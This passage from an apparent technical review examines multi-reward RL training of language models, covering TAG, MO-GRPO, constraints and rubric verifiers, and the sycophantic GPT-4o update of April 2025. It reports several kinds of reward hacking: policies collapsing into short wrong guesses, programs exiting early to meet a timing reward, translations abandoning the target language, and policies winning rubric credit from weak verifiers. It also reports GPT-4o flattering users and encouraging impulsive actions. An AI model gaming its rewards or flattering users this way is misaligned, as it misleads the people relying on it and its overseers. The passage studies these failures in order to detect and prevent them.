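TAG's advantage was smaller on Llama models with a brevity reward. At 8 billion parameters, TAG reached 62.7% accuracy, while equal weights and the lower-of-two rule both ended between 55% and 62%. Training on correctness alone reached 76.6%, so adding the brevity reward lowered accuracy under every method. On Qwen3-1.7B, about 39% of answers after TAG training were short and wrong, compared with 7% after correctness-only training. TAG gives no reward for wrong answers, whether short or long, so the policy also came to answer briefly on problems it could not solve.

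In the coding runs, a program earned the primary reward by passing all tests and the auxiliary reward by running within a time threshold. With a threshold of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can meet, weighting the two rewards equally lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350. With a threshold of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, most programs exited immediately and pass@4 fell to 0.108. TAG's pass@4 was 0.595 at 60 milliseconds and 0.585 at 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.593 for training on correctness alone. TAG improved speed only modestly. At the 60-millisecond threshold, 21.5% of its programs were correct and faster than the human reference solution, compared with 20.1% under equal weights.

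### Rescaling and constraining the rewards

MO-GRPO addresses a different problem with sums. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, point out that GRPO mostly follows whichever reward varies more. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO standardises each of the $K$ rewards separately before adding them:

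$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{s_k}$$

Both correlations then become 0.71, whatever the original scales.

The MO-GRPO paper reports a test on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT, a learned metric) and one for readability. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. A Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it wrote no Japanese at all. GPT-4o-mini preferred its output to the starting model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

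The same thing happened in Chinese, where 68.7% of the GRPO model's translations were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for the wrong language, GRPO's share dropped to 1.2%, and its win rate against the starting model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Fixing the faulty reward therefore removed most of the difference between the methods.

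In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned preference model, RM-Mistral-7B, with a rule that rewards answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the preference score but moved answers further from the reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, which they consider the right outcome because the two rewards conflict. They did not have an independent judge rate these answers, so the result could equally mean that the policy learned very little.

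In the Qwen runs, MO-GRPO collapsed much as the equal sum did, with a pass@4 of 0.217 in the brevity setting and 0.021 in the negative-number setting. MO-GRPO rescales the rewards to give them equal influence, which does not help when one should take priority. Rescaling can even give the easier reward more weight. For example, a group of eight answers might contain six long correct answers, one short wrong guess and one long wrong answer. With a plain sum, GRPO gives the guess and each correct answer the same advantage, 0.38. MO-GRPO gives the guess 0.91 and each correct answer 0.20. Because only one answer is short, the brevity reward varies less than the correctness reward, so dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives brevity more weight.

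The proof about symmetric rules does not cover MO-GRPO. In simulations with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, guesses took over faster under MO-GRPO than under GRPO. When $\eta$ was raised to 0.2 and worked solutions started ahead, they survived under MO-GRPO but not under GRPO. So MO-GRPO can do better than a plain sum when the rewards are easier to earn together. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal weighting may be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others.

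Constraints are an older approach, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2024 for over-optimisation of reward models. Li, Woo and colleagues adapted it by requiring that at least half the answers earn the auxiliary reward. Training maximises $R_P + \nu R_A$ and adjusts the multiplier after each batch:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \text{share earning } R_A)\big)$$

The multiplier on the brevity reward starts at 0.5. If every answer is short, it reaches zero after 20 batches, after which only correctness is rewarded. Qwen3-4B still ended with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222. By the time the brevity reward disappeared, the policy probably no longer wrote any worked solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce. On the two Llama models, the same method kept accuracy above 60% in the brevity setting. These runs set a minimum for an easy, rule-based reward,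 so they are weak evidence of how constraints work with several learned reward models.

### Rubrics

Developers increasingly use rubrics to score answers to open-ended questions, because no program can check those answers. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the ones worth 5 and 2, the reward is 0.7. Like attribute ratings, a rubric splits quality into parts, but the parts change with the prompt.

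Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical and science questions. They compared a weak and a strong verifier, and used three frontier models from different companies as judges to check the verdicts. At regular checkpoints, they counted how many of the verifier's newly credited criteria all three judges rejected.

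| | Weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judges before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the judges before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that all judges rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits that all judges rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the policy was by the end mostly learning how to obtain undeserved credit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in the medical runs.

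The verifiers made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it merely implied the required statement, or when it addressed the right topic without making the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to combine verifiers in an ensemble.

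Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the judges' scores peaked, while the training reward was still rising at or near the end of training.

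A stronger verifier does not make up for qualities that the rubric omits. After medical training with the strong verifier, three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the starting policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The warning signal could not have detected this, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric.

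The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% concerned verified correctness or things to avoid. This is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts for a proxy that omits attributes people care about. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They did not retrain with different weights, and they ran each configuration once. Judges without a rubric may also undervalue completeness, which matters in a medical answer.

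External benchmarks can miss the same problem. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end of training. HealthBench also puts 76% of its weight on what an answer contains, so a policy that learns to include more can score higher without writing better answers.

Several methods try to protect rubrics at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts. *CARE* (2026) updates the criteria during training, since a fixed rubric cannot cover exploits that appear only later. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the policy's target keeps changing. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The study also graded policies throughout training on benchmarks outside their training data. On these benchmarks, the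 training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores first rose together and then diverged. Optimisation was changing the answers at the same time, so the divergence cannot be attributed to the new prompts alone.

Li, Woo and colleagues tested random reward dropping on mathematics by removing the auxiliary reward in half of the groups, with mixed results. Under this method, Qwen3-4B resisted the reward for negative numbers but still collapsed into short guesses when the auxiliary reward was for brevity. Qwen3-1.7B collapsed in both settings. These results are only weak evidence against the original method, because dropping one of two rewards is much cruder than dropping part of a long rubric.

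None of these methods removes a bias that affects every criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the verifier's score as true quality plus a joint bias plus noise. The bias can be a preference for long answers, for example, or for answers that include a claim of success. If a long answer makes the verifier more lenient on all ten criteria of a rubric, the average score is as biased as the individual scores.

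### How far this applies to attribute ratings

A program can check the maths and coding rewards, such as whether a number is right or an answer has fewer than 200 tokens, so the policies earned them by meeting the criteria. Attribute scores are predictions and can be wrong. They are also continuous and correlated, whereas the proof assumes two rewards that are either earned or not.

SMORM-F avoids the problem because its policy receives only the BT score. SMORM-L, which averages the predicted attributes, is the mode closest to an equal sum. Since verbosity is nearly unrelated to helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and much easier to increase, the two-reward model suggests that a policy trained on the plain average would tend to write longer answers rather than more correct ones. Zhang and colleagues' curves for SMORM-M, which includes that average, did not fall, but the BT score supplied half of the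 total and their length limit capped the gain from verbosity. ArmoRM's gating varies the weights with the prompt, but the score for any one prompt is still a weighted sum.

TAG instead suggests counting complexity and verbosity only if the correctness score is high enough. This gating would stop a policy from using a good style score to offset a false answer. It would also make the whole reward depend on one learned prediction, so a fabrication wrongly scored as correct would still have all its other scores counted in full. None of these studies has tested gating with learned attribute scores.

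### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In the best-documented case from a deployed model, a new reward upset the balance of the existing ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous model the next day.

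According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on reward signals from several sources, and their relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

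A new answer has no user ratings yet, so the new signal was probably a model trained to predict them. If so, a learned reward model failed in deployment, though its predictions may have been accurate. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, the model learned its data correctly, but those users were judging by a different standard than the one OpenAI wanted to apply. That would be closer to annotation shift than to a policy exploiting errors in a score.

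The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI says the metrics it uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the new reward, like a gold model that shares the proxy's flaws. The testers' impressions were a more independent check, and they conflicted with the test's results.

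OpenAI's account is consistent with the two-reward model, in which an easier reward draws the policy away from a more important one, but it does not confirm that this happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change may have contributed. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals, the formula that combined them, or reward curves from training. It also did not report results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, or with the signal but with the primary reward restored to its old influence. Those two runs would have shown whether the new reward was harmful in itself or only because it weakened the primary reward's influence.
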